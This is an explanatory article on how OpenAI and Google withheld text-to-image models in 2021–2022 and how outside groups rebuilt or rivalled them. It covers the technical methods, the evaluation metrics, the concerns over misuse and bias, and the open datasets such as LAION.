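# Open reimplementations of text-to-image generators after DALL-E and Imagen

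## What OpenAI and Google built, and why they held it back

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Given the prompt "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", it produces a new picture of that scene. Between January 2021 and June 2022, the American companies OpenAI and Google announced five such programs: DALL-E, GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti. The companies published papers on how the programs worked but, with one partial exception, withheld the programs from the public. Their main reasons were that people could use the programs to make deceptive or abusive pictures, and that the programs had learned prejudice and offensive material from the web.

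Volunteers, start-ups and university researchers soon offered generators that anyone could download. Some were reimplementations, meaning new code, and sometimes newly trained models, that followed a lab's published description. Others, such as Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, were independent developments that reached a similar ability by a different published method.

Programs that turn text into pictures predate DALL-E and Imagen. WordsEye, built in 2001, analysed the grammar of a sentence, picked three-dimensional objects from a library and placed them in a scene. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), Google's paper on its Parti model, notes that WordsEye could follow exact counts, sizes and positions, though its range was much narrower than that of later systems. Around 2016 researchers began to train neural networks on captioned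 pictures of birds and flowers. The generators of 2021 and 2022 trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web and could attempt almost any prompt.

### Paper, code, weights and access

All five generators are neural networks, which are long calculations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on batches of examples and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The final numbers are called weights, or parameters. DALL-E has 12 billion of them.

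A lab can publish a paper about a network without releasing anything else. A good paper describes the design and training recipe in enough detail for another group to write its own program and train it. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Imagen, lists the sizes of the networks, 2.5 million training steps and 2,048 examples per step. It also reports that Google used 256 of its own chips to train the network that draws the first small picture and 128 for those that enlarge it. Another group can work out from these figures what a copy would require, but it still has to find the training pictures and the chips.

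Publishing a model's code saves others the programming, but publishing its weights also saves them the training, which is the expensive part. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) passed about five billion examples through their main network during training, but the finished model could draw a picture in 15 seconds on a single graphics processor. Anyone who has the weights can run the model in private, delete any filter that came with the code, and train the model further on pictures they choose, which is called fine-tuning. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence permits.

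Hosted access lets the public use a model without getting a copy of it. The user types a prompt on a web page, and the owner's servers run the model and send back only the picture. The owner can refuse prompts, inspect pictures, keep records and close accounts, controls that don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights at home. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, filters reject prompts and uploaded pictures that may break the company's content policy, and both software and staff watch for misuse. Michigan Public (2022) reported that users who kept trying to break the rules got a warning that they could lose their accounts. OpenAI still uses such checks. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one on the text of a request, another on any picture the user uploads, and a last one on the finished image before the user sees it.

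Google kept its own training data private, but it also trained both Imagen and Parti on LAION-400M, a public list of links to about 400 million web images with their captions. Part of the training data for the two withheld models was therefore already available to anyone who wanted to build a rival.

### Two families of generator

DALL-E and Parti are autoregressive image models. Such a model writes a picture in much the way that a language model writes a sentence, one symbol after another. A separate network, the image tokenizer, first learns to compress pictures into a grid of tokens, each of them an entry in a fixed vocabulary of visual fragments. The generator then learns to predict each token from the caption and from the tokens before it:

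$$p_\theta(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},c)$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $z_i$ is the $i$-th image token, $n$ is the number of tokens in the picture, and $\theta$ are the model's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the model assigns high probability to the tokens of real pictures. To generate a picture, the computer samples the first token, feeds it back in, samples the next, and continues until the grid is full. The tokenizer's decoder then turns the grid into pixels. DALL-E fills a grid of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

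Parti, the last of the five, shows what this method could and could not do by mid-2022. Google trained it at four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. Human judges preferred the largest version to the next largest, with 3 billion parameters, 62.7% of the time for matching the prompt and 56.8% of the time for realism. The 20-billion version could spell short phrases on a sign and draw a particular model of Porsche, while the 3-billion version drew a plausible car that never existed. But even the largest version could count only to about seven, placed objects to the left or right more or less at random, and drew bananas when the prompt asked for a plate without any. Because size improved the results, a group that later copied the published method faithfully could still end up with a weaker model if it couldn't afford to train one as large.

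GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen produce their pictures by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. To train one, engineers take a real picture $x_0$ and spoil it by a known amount:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $t$ is a step number between 1 and $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly one towards zero as $t$ grows. At small $t$ the result is a slightly grainy photograph; at $t=T$ it is practically pure noise. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the spoiled picture and the step number and has to guess the noise that went in. Its error is

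$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

which is the squared difference between the true noise and the guess, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over steps, pictures and draws of noise. A network that can guess the noise in a picture can also take some of it away. Repeated from pure noise downwards, this yields a new picture; Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps for the samples in their paper. In a text-to-image model the network also receives the caption $c$, which tells it what sort of picture it is supposed to find in the noise.

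The caption on its own steers the process too weakly, and all three diffusion systems strengthen it with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the engineers blank out the caption in a share of the examples (a fifth of them for GLIDE, a tenth for Imagen), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without. At each drawing step the computer then makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

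$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)\bigr)$$

Here $\emptyset$ is the empty caption, $s$ is the guidance scale, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the prediction that the computer uses. With $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary captioned prediction. With $s=3$, the value Nichol and colleagues chose for their comparison with human judges, the caption shifts the prediction three times as far. Higher values make the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less, and Saharia and colleagues found that very high values also turned the colours garish until they added a correction. The formula is short and public, and Parti, which belongs to the other family, applies the same sum to its token predictions.

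### CLIP and FID

Two further tools appear in nearly every paper on these systems. One is CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to score how well a picture fits a text. One network turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, another turns a caption $c$ into a list $g(c)$ of the same length, and the score is their dot product, $f(x)\cdot g(c)$. CLIP trains on batches of captioned pictures, learning to give each picture a high score with its own caption and a low score with the other captions in the batch. OpenAI released the weights of several CLIP models, so people outside the company could score pictures against text even while the generators stayed inside.

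CLIP can rank finished pictures. For the samples in the DALL-E announcement, OpenAI generated 512 candidates per caption and showed the 32 that CLIP scored highest. CLIP can steer a generator by pushing each drawing step towards a higher score. Researchers also average CLIP scores over many pictures to grade a whole system.

However, grading a system by the same score used to steer it is risky, as Nichol and colleagues found. Steering GLIDE with CLIP raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but human judges preferred classifier-free guidance. On a chess-style rating for matching the caption, it scored 110.9 and CLIP steering scored 29.3, and the gap for realism was wider. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the steered pictures exploited quirks of the scoring model.

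The other tool is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones. An older image-recognition network, Inception, reduces every picture to a list of features. The distance compares the average and the spread of those features in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

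In this formula, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and the generated pictures, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better. The usual test gives 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to a generator that was not trained on COCO. On this test, Saharia and colleagues reported 12.24 for GLIDE, 10.39 for DALL-E 2 and 7.27 for Imagen.

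FID scores for the same model can differ between papers. Saharia and colleagues reported 17.89 for DALL-E, while Nichol and colleagues had reported about 28. Procedures vary, for example in whether researchers crop or squeeze the reference photographs. FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. A difference of a point or two between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, which is why the labs also paid people to compare pictures side by side.

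### The five announcements

OpenAI presented DALL-E on 5 January 2021. Its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), included sample images and an outline of the method, and a paper followed. Outsiders could view the samples but could not enter their own prompts. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it planned to analyse effects on jobs, bias in the output, and longer-term ethical questions, but it did not argue for withholding the weights.

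GLIDE, published in December 2021, is the partial exception. OpenAI released code and weights for a 300-million-parameter version trained on filtered images, along with a small CLIP model, but withheld the 3.5-billion-parameter version that was the paper's main subject.

OpenAI first tried controlled access in this line of work with DALL-E 2, in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and includes a full table of training settings. According to the paper, the version behind OpenAI's service had a modified design, trained for longer, and learned from a larger set of pictures that the company had filtered for looks and safety. The published details were therefore a guide to rebuilding only the research model.

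Very few people could use that product at first. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported up to 400 "trusted users", made up of 200 OpenAI employees, a few researchers, ten creatives and 165 friends of the company, including board members and some Microsoft staff. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) later gave the figure as 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. The two counts agree if OpenAI left out its own staff. By 18 May, OpenAI was preparing to admit up to 1,000 people a week.

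Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, but did not give the public access to either. It did publish two sets of test prompts, DrawBench (200 prompts) with Imagen and PartiPrompts (1,600) with Parti, so that other groups could measure their own generators on the same tasks.

| Generator | What the lab published | What the lab kept | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (OpenAI, January 2021) | Announcement with samples; paper | Weights and code of the generator | No public access |
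| GLIDE (OpenAI, December 2021) | Paper; code; weights of a small filtered version and of a small CLIP model | Weights of the 3.5-billion-parameter version | Anyone, for the small version only |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Paper with training settings; a document on risks | Weights and code; the modified production version | Up to 400 people, half of them staff, through OpenAI's servers |
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | Paper with samples; 200 test prompts | Weights, code and internal training data | No public access |
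| Parti (Google, June 2022) | Paper with samples; 1,600 test prompts | Weights, code and training data | No public access |

For every system in the table, the labs published a paper that explained the ideas and usually gave enough numbers for a competent group to estimate what a copy would cost. They withheld the trained models and, in every case but GLIDE, the generator's code.

### Misuse

OpenAI and Google cited deception most often as a reason for holding back. Nichol and colleagues warned that an unrestricted release would "significantly reduce the skills required to create convincing disinformation or Deepfakes" (realistic fakes of real people). People could already fake photographs with editing software, but the researchers worried that many more would be able to.

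OpenAI described the risks of DALL-E 2 in "Risks and Limitations", by Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues. Its central warning, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, was that such models could produce "a wide range of deceptive and otherwise harmful content" and could change how people judge the authenticity of pictures in general. Even if no fake succeeds, people have grounds to doubt a genuine picture once anyone can make a convincing one. Ramesh and colleagues made the same point and judged DALL-E 2 riskier than GLIDE because it worked better.

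Google's researchers named harassment as well as misinformation as risks. The Parti team considered invisible watermarks, which would let anyone check whether a picture came from Parti, but noted that a watermark does little for a person whose likeness is used without consent. They wrote that Parti was not meant for generating pictures of people. Many of their own prompts used bears, wombats and raccoons where they might have used humans, although their test set also included prompts about people.

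OpenAI had a separate worry about sexual pictures, which it dealt with mainly by removing the most explicit ones from DALL-E 2's training data. It also forbade adult content in its rules for users. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), removing sexual content made DALL-E 2 draw fewer women in general, which the researchers considered a harm in itself.

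Most of these concerns were predictions. Saharia and colleagues supported their sentence on harassment and misinformation with a 2019 law-review article on deepfakes, and had no record of harm from text-to-image generators to cite. OpenAI had somewhat more evidence, since it had asked 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for ways to abuse DALL-E 2. One of their main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users, which OpenAI did.

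### Bias and offensive content

The labs had firmer evidence about what the models had picked up from the web. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it. Saharia and colleagues had trained Imagen on that collection, and they took the audit as support for their judgement that the model was "not suitable for public use at this time". Their own small internal tests also found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Imagen also drew people less well than other things. Judges who compared its pictures with real photographs chose Imagen's as more realistic about 39% of the time overall, and about 44% once the researchers removed prompts that mentioned people.

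The Parti team filtered its main training data heavily, then added LAION-400M at a late stage because it improved the results. The model began to produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images in some contexts. In informal tests, prompts about wedding clothes produced images of mostly Western and stereotypically female dress.

OpenAI knew that DALL-E 2 had similar faults. Its risk document included the model's pictures of "lawyers" and "flight attendants" as examples of gender and racial bias, and Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof remedy. Yet OpenAI opened a preview and Google did not. Google treated bias as a reason against any public use, even through a hosted service. Filters against malicious users would not have met that objection, because an innocent prompt can also produce a stereotyped picture. OpenAI treated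 bias as something to disclose, measure and reduce while a small group was already using the model.

### Time to study and prepare

OpenAI described its preview as a way of learning. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), published about six weeks after launch, counted more than 3 million pictures and said that the company had improved its text filters. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* said that early users had also flagged biased and sensitive images, which the company used to test a later correction. Brundage defended the preview by arguing that a lab cannot predict everything from the inside and needs "to get in contact with reality". Vox's reporter objected that many of the problems were already familiar, so it was unclear that finding more of them justified even a limited launch.

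Google wanted more time before giving the public access to its models. Saharia and colleagues promised to work on a way of releasing models that "balances the value of external auditing with the risks of unrestricted open-access". The Parti researchers explained "our decision not to release our models, code or data at this time" and proposed to measure bias more carefully and develop filters for prompts and outputs. Neither paper names a test that a model would have to pass before release, so an outsider could not have known when a model was ready.

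How much time a company gains by withholding a model also depends on what others do in the meantime, and both companies knew this. The Parti paper notes that intense interest from many research groups had led to rapid development. OpenAI's risk document acknowledges that the preview itself, even if harmless, "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". By this reasoning, a lab that publicizes its results shortens the time it hopes to gain by keeping the weights, but both companies publicized theirs.

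### The commercial motive

None of the papers mentions money as a reason for withholding. Critics and rivals still suspected a commercial motive, and the clearest reason to suspect one is how OpenAI went on to sell DALL-E 2. At the launch in April, OpenAI called it a research project, but The Decoder's *OpenAI DALL-E puts the art in artificial intelligence* reported that the company already planned to bring it to market in the summer. The paid beta opened in July. After a free monthly allowance, users paid 15 dollars for 115 credits, according to Michigan Public, and each prompt used one credit. OpenAI could charge by the prompt only while customers had to use its servers, and publishing the weights would have let them run the model elsewhere.

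Stability AI, the start-up behind Stable Diffusion, made the contrast part of its marketing. In September 2022 its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that the company was "putting the open back in AI". VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* quoted this alongside OpenAI's statement that a system as powerful as DALL-E called for step-by-step deployment. Jeffries was promoting a competing product, so his slogan is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives.

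The most direct testimony about competition from inside OpenAI, however, suggests that it encouraged release. Brundage told Vox that some researchers were keen to get DALL-E 2 out because "they were seeing that others were catching up". Vox itself complained that profit and prestige push companies to launch too early. Commercial pressure probably hastened hosted access while discouraging the release of weights. Safety concerns and business interests both favored a filtered service on the company's own machines, so OpenAI's conduct in 2022 cannot show which mattered more. Google, by contrast, offered no access to Imagen or Parti when it announced them, even for payment. It may still have wanted to keep an advantage for later products, but readers cannot test that from its papers.

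## The first attempts to rebuild DALL-E, 2021

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and published the method in detail the next month. Some outsiders who wanted a similar program used CLIP, which OpenAI had released, to steer existing image generators. Others wrote and trained their own versions of DALL-E, but most of them ran short of captioned pictures.

### How DALL-E works

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes two networks that OpenAI trained one after the other, an image tokenizer and a generator. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 196,608 numbers. The tokenizer's encoder reduces it to a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, so the generator has 192 times fewer symbols to predict. This reduction can distort or erase fine details such as fur, shop lettering and thin lines.

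Training this tokenizer raises a difficulty. The usual method adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, which works only if the error changes smoothly, and a choice of one token out of 8,192 jumps from one value to another. Ramesh and colleagues therefore let each cell hold a blend of all the tokens during training. The share of token $k$ in the blend is

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\bigl((\ell_k+g_k)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

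where $\ell_k$ is the encoder's score for token $k$, $g_k$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. The team lowered $\tau$ from 1 to 1/16 as training went on. At low temperatures one token takes nearly the whole share, so the blend ends up close to the single choice that the finished system needs.

The other network is a transformer, the design that most language models use, with 64 layers and 12 billion parameters. It reads a caption as up to 256 text tokens, followed by the image tokens, and learns to predict the text as well as the picture. Its training error is

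$$L=\tfrac18\,L_{\text{text}}+\tfrac78\,L_{\text{image}}$$

where each term is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of that kind, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The image term has the larger weight because pictures were the aim. To save computing, each image token can draw on the whole caption but only on some of the earlier image tokens, such as those in the same row or column.

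OpenAI collected about 250 million captioned pictures from the internet for training. These included Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, as well as others from Wikipedia and a filtered part of YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photographs. OpenAI discarded pictures that were very tall or wide, and those whose captions were very short, not in English, or boilerplate such as "photographed on" followed by a date.

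Ramesh and colleagues trained the transformer on 1,024 graphics processors for 430,000 steps. Its weights filled 24 gigabytes, but each processor had only 16, so they split the weights across the eight processors in each machine. They found it hardest to keep the training stable with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones but cover a much narrower range. Small corrections to the weights were rounding to zero, so they scaled the corrections up separately in each block of the network. They also published the procedure.

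Ranking more candidates with CLIP clearly improved the FID score up to about 32 candidates per caption, and only slowly after that. In votes among five judges, DALL-E's picture beat DF-GAN's, a leading earlier system, 90% of the time for realism and 93% for matching the caption. However, DALL-E did badly on specialised subjects, and its FID on a set of bird photographs was nearly 40 points worse than the best earlier result. When prompted for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes drew both animals wearing sweaters.

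OpenAI released DALL-E's tokenizer but did not release its transformer. The tokenizer can compress and rebuild an existing image, but it cannot generate one from a caption, because only the transformer learns which image tokens go with which words. In August, Schuhmann (2021) wrote in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that OpenAI had also released small and medium versions of CLIP, but not the training code.

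### Steering an existing generator with CLIP

A program can use CLIP to make a picture, although CLIP itself doesn't draw. The program starts from noise and keeps changing the picture in whatever direction raises its CLIP score, which is possible because a computer can calculate how a small change to the picture would affect the score. Ryan Murdock's Big Sleep was an early program of this kind. An early project page for an attempt to rebuild DALL-E, *DALL-E in Pytorch*, recommended Big Sleep and a similar program, Deep Daze, as stopgaps: "Before we replicate this, we can settle for Deep Daze or Big Sleep".

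Katherine Crowson's version has been public since April 2021, and Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, later explained it in full. VQGAN is an image model that another group had already published. Like DALL-E's tokenizer, it converts pictures into a grid of codes and back, and it takes no text at all. The program combines it with CLIP in a loop:

1. VQGAN's decoder turns a set of codes, random at the start, into a picture.
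2. The program cuts many random crops from the picture and flips, tilts, recolours or adds noise to each.
3. CLIP converts the prompt and every crop into lists of numbers, and the program measures how far apart they are.
4. The program calculates which small change to the codes would reduce the average distance, makes that change, and returns to the first step.

The paper's pictures took 400 rounds each. In symbols, the program searches for codes $z$ that make this quantity small:

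$$L(z)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\bigl(f(a_k(G(z))),\,g(c)\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

Here $G$ is the VQGAN decoder, $a_k$ is the $k$-th random crop and alteration, $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text networks, and $c$ is the prompt. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between the vectors that $f$ and $g$ produce. The last term, with strength $\alpha$, pulls the codes $z$ towards zero. The method needs no training because it changes only $z$ and keeps the weights of VQGAN and CLIP fixed. Together the two models have 227 million parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion.

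The direction that CLIP's guidance gives for a single picture is noisy. Averaging over many crops makes it steadier, because most of what makes a picture recognisable survives a crop or a tilt. Pulling the codes towards zero suppresses the patches of stray texture that Crowson and colleagues often saw without it.

The pictures tend to have a strong style and a loose composition. The formula compares each crop with the whole prompt and has no term for a sensible layout, so the program can probably lower the distance by scattering pieces of the subject across the canvas. Style is easier to match because van Gogh's brushwork can appear in any crop. Photographic realism was not the main aim of Crowson and colleagues. They asked for "a painting by" each of six artists and ran the results through Google's reverse image search. Each time, the closest match was a real painting by that artist, although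 the team conceded that many of the images lacked cohesion.

The team also wanted to compare its program, VQGAN-CLIP, with DALL-E and the full GLIDE, but OpenAI refused access. Crowson and colleagues complained that outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's employees for assurance that the two models existed and worked as described. They instead used minDALL-E, a small Korean copy of DALL-E, and the reduced version of GLIDE that OpenAI had released. People rated how well pictures matched twelve prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, GLIDE with CLIP steering 3.3, minDALL-E 2.7, and GLIDE with classifier-free guidance 2.3. The test favored the other models, since the team showed the best of five pictures from each of them but only a single attempt from its own program.

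That is a good result against the models that outsiders could download, but it is little evidence of how the program compares with DALL-E. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, many of them for paintings and drawings. They also told the raters to prioritize how well a picture matched the prompt over its quality, which favors a program that only improves the match.

OpenAI withheld DALL-E and released only CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, but about three months after the DALL-E announcement others had combined CLIP with another group's VQGAN to make a working text-to-image program. This method, CLIP-guided generation, could also edit an existing picture if the user started the loop from that picture instead of noise. Its output lacked realism, however, and the labs' fears about deception depended mostly on realism.

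### DALLE-pytorch and the limits of code

Phil Wang, a programmer who publishes as "lucidrains", wrote *DALLE-pytorch*, the best-known attempt to rebuild DALL-E itself. It is free to download.

The code defines the network and how to train it, but the network produces only noise until someone trains it. Volunteers' early training runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. One volunteer, Hannu, trained a 6-layer model on 2,000 landscape pictures, while OpenAI trained a 64-layer model on 250 million image-text pairs. An engineer at the Korean company Naver trained another model on a set of bird pictures, according to SourceForge's *DALL-E in Pytorch*, a later description of the project. Such models can draw landscapes or birds but cannot respond to arbitrary prompts.

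OpenAI's partial release let users of Wang's code plug in the published tokenizer and skip half of the training. They still had to train the transformer, which required processors and data. Schuhmann estimated that the largest open sets of captioned pictures held around 10 million pairs, enough to train interesting models but not the best ones. YFCC100M was larger, but many of its captions had little to do with the photographs, and OpenAI's researchers kept only 15 million pairs when they cleaned it for an earlier experiment. In August 2021 Schuhmann judged the replication effort, which by then included a small model called DALL-E mini, "still far from achieving the same performance as the original".

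### CogView, ruDALL-E and minDALL-E

Three organisations had more computing power than the volunteers and used it to train larger models, whose weights they released. All three models use DALL-E's basic design, a tokenizer followed by a transformer.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training pairs | Prompts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (withheld) | OpenAI | January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million | English |
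| CogView | Tsinghua University, with Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | May 2021 | 4 billion | 30 million | Chinese |
| ruDALL-E Malevich | Sber, a Russian bank | November 2021 | 1.3 billion | 120 million | Russian |
| minDALL-E | Kakao Brain, part of the Korean internet company Kakao | December 2021 | 1.3 billion | 14 million | English |

CogView came less than five months after DALL-E. It isn't quite a copy, since Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *CogView* that OpenAI had "independently proposed the same idea" and published it earlier. But the two designs are very close, and even share the 32-by-32 grid and the 8,192 image tokens. The team machine-translated about half of the training captions from English and trained the model on 512 graphics processors, half as many as OpenAI used.

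Ding and colleagues also had trouble with 16-bit numbers, one of the hardest engineering problems in OpenAI's paper. An ordinary transformer of this size broke down within 1,000 training steps because some values grew too large for the format. They found OpenAI's remedy complicated and slow, so they devised their own simpler one. It rescales the values at the end of each block as well as at the start, and it changes the order of some calculations to avoid large intermediate results.

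The CogView team reported better FID scores than DALL-E's. On unblurred pictures the difference was negligible, 27.1 for CogView and 27.5 for DALL-E. The team also repeated a test from OpenAI's paper that blurred both the real and the generated pictures, so that the score depended less on the fine detail that tokenizers lose. With a slight blur, CogView scored 19.4 and DALL-E scored 28.0. With the heaviest blur, CogView scored 23.6 and DALL-E scored 85.0.

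These figures don't establish that CogView was the better generator. Ding and colleagues had to read DALL-E's scores off the charts in OpenAI's paper, and they raised the contrast of their own pictures by half before scoring them. The two systems also chose their samples differently. OpenAI took the best of 512 according to CLIP, and CogView's team took the best of 60 according to a measure of its own, called caption loss:

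$$\text{CapLoss}(x,t)=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{i}-\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

For this, the researchers fine-tuned CogView to predict the words $t_i$ of a caption $t$ from a picture $x$. A low value means that the caption is easy to predict from the picture. They found that choosing samples this way gave better FID scores than choosing them with CLIP, so part of CogView's lead may come from the selection. They also suspected that DALL-E had been trained on many cartoons and computer drawings, which would make its textures differ from those of the photographs in the test. That would worsen its FID without making it worse at following prompts.

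OpenAI had not released DALL-E, so human judges could not compare its pictures with CogView's side by side. In a test that Ding and colleagues ran instead, judges chose CogView's picture as the best of five 37% of the time, far more often than those of three older systems. They chose a real photograph that had passed through CogView's tokenizer 60% of the time. On the only measure available for comparing the two, CogView appears to have come close to DALL-E on everyday scenes, with a third of the parameters and about an eighth of the data.

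Like OpenAI, Ding and colleagues worried about misuse. They compared CogView to deepfakes and warned that people could use it to create images for misinformation, but they still published the code and the weights.

Sber trained two versions of its model, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 12 billion, as many as DALL-E. Its public code page, ai-forever's *ruDALL-E*, offered the smaller version and listed the larger as coming "soon". According to Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the release also included a Russian counterpart of CLIP to rank the generated images and a model to enlarge them, so users had substitutes for every part of OpenAI's system. Sergei Markov of Sber told the software company Serokell, in *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, that the training pictures came from the web, research collections and classic art. He said he did not know why OpenAI had not made its work easier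 to reproduce, and that Sber's release was meant to encourage openness.

minDALL-E was the most modest of the three. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *minDALL-E on Conceptual Captions*, released it on 14 December for non-commercial use. Its 14 million training pairs were about what the public collections could supply. The low ratings in Crowson's test suggest what a model of this size and diet could do, although the raters saw only twelve of its pictures. Kakao Brain soon moved on to a different design, and Kakao Brain (2022) announced a successor with 3.9 billion parameters and 30 million pairs the following April. Researchers nevertheless kept using minDALL-E as a stand-in. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a study of how well models handle pictures of food, tested it because the weights of the original DALL-E were still unavailable.

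### LAION and the missing data

Volunteers who had gathered around Wang's code decided to build the missing dataset and formed LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, a non-profit group that organises its work on the chat service Discord. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) credit Wang with inspiring the group and helping to create its community. LAION published its first large dataset, LAION-400M, on 20 August 2021. It contained 413 million English image-text pairs, more than OpenAI had used for DALL-E.

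LAION collected its pairs of pictures and text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of public web pages and gives the copies away. Many web pages attach a short description, called alt text, to each picture for people who cannot see it. LAION's programs searched the copies for pictures with alt text and downloaded them. They dropped any pair if the text had fewer than five characters, the picture file was smaller than five kilobytes, or the same web address and text were already in the collection.

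Most of what remains after these steps is still useless for training, because alt text is often a file name, an advertisement or a string of search terms. Nobody could check billions of pairs by hand, so LAION had CLIP do it. For a picture $x$ and a text $c$, the program calculates the cosine similarity

$$s(x,c)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

which is the CLIP score with the lengths of the two lists divided out, so that it always lies between −1 and 1. LAION kept a pair only if $s$ was at least 0.3. The volunteers had tried several thresholds and looked at how well the surviving texts fitted their pictures. Values of 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed acceptable too, but they settled on the stricter one.

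The work was cheap. At its fastest, the system added 25 million pairs a day using 100 small download programs and a single gaming graphics card. LAION members, a Reddit community of data collectors and various friends lent their machines for a few months. LAION then published the web addresses and texts, about 50 gigabytes, and left users to download the pictures, which remained under their owners' copyright. One ordinary computer with a fast connection could download 100 million pictures in 20 hours.

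CLIP also served as the safety filter. It tagged pictures that looked sexual, and the program deleted tagged or doubtful pairs if the text or the picture also suggested children. LAION checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found only three bad captions. The sample also contained twelve unsuitable pictures, of which the filter had caught four. Twelve is a small number to generalise from, but if the sample is representative, the full dataset would contain about 1.4 million such pictures, most of them untagged. This is less reassuring than Schuhmann's summary, which called the problem too rare to be an issue.

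LAION collected its second dataset, LAION-5B, between September 2021 and January 2022 and announced it on 31 March. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes a similar pipeline at a larger scale, with some 300 cheap rented servers downloading pictures at any time. LAION lowered the similarity threshold to 0.28 for English text and used a multilingual version of CLIP with a threshold of 0.26 for everything else. The filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English text. The contributors were unpaid, and the sponsors included the start-ups Hugging Face and Stability AI.

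To test the data, Schuhmann and colleagues trained new CLIP models on it using a German supercomputer. They measured how often each model could name the object in a photograph without special training for the task. On the main test, the English part of LAION-5B nearly matched OpenAI's private data. OpenAI's largest design scored 75.6% with OpenAI's data, 72.8% with LAION-400M and 75.2% with the English part of LAION-5B. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took at home for testing, where the models scored 69.0%, 59.9% and 65.5%, respectively. OpenAI never released its data, and most public copies of CLIP still rely on LAION's, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

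*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the method as circular, because OpenAI's CLIP chose the pairs and engineers then trained new CLIP models on them. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that their data inherited CLIP's flaws and biases. They had used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models because the larger ones were not yet public when they began, and they expected that it had kept some poor pairs and discarded some good ones.

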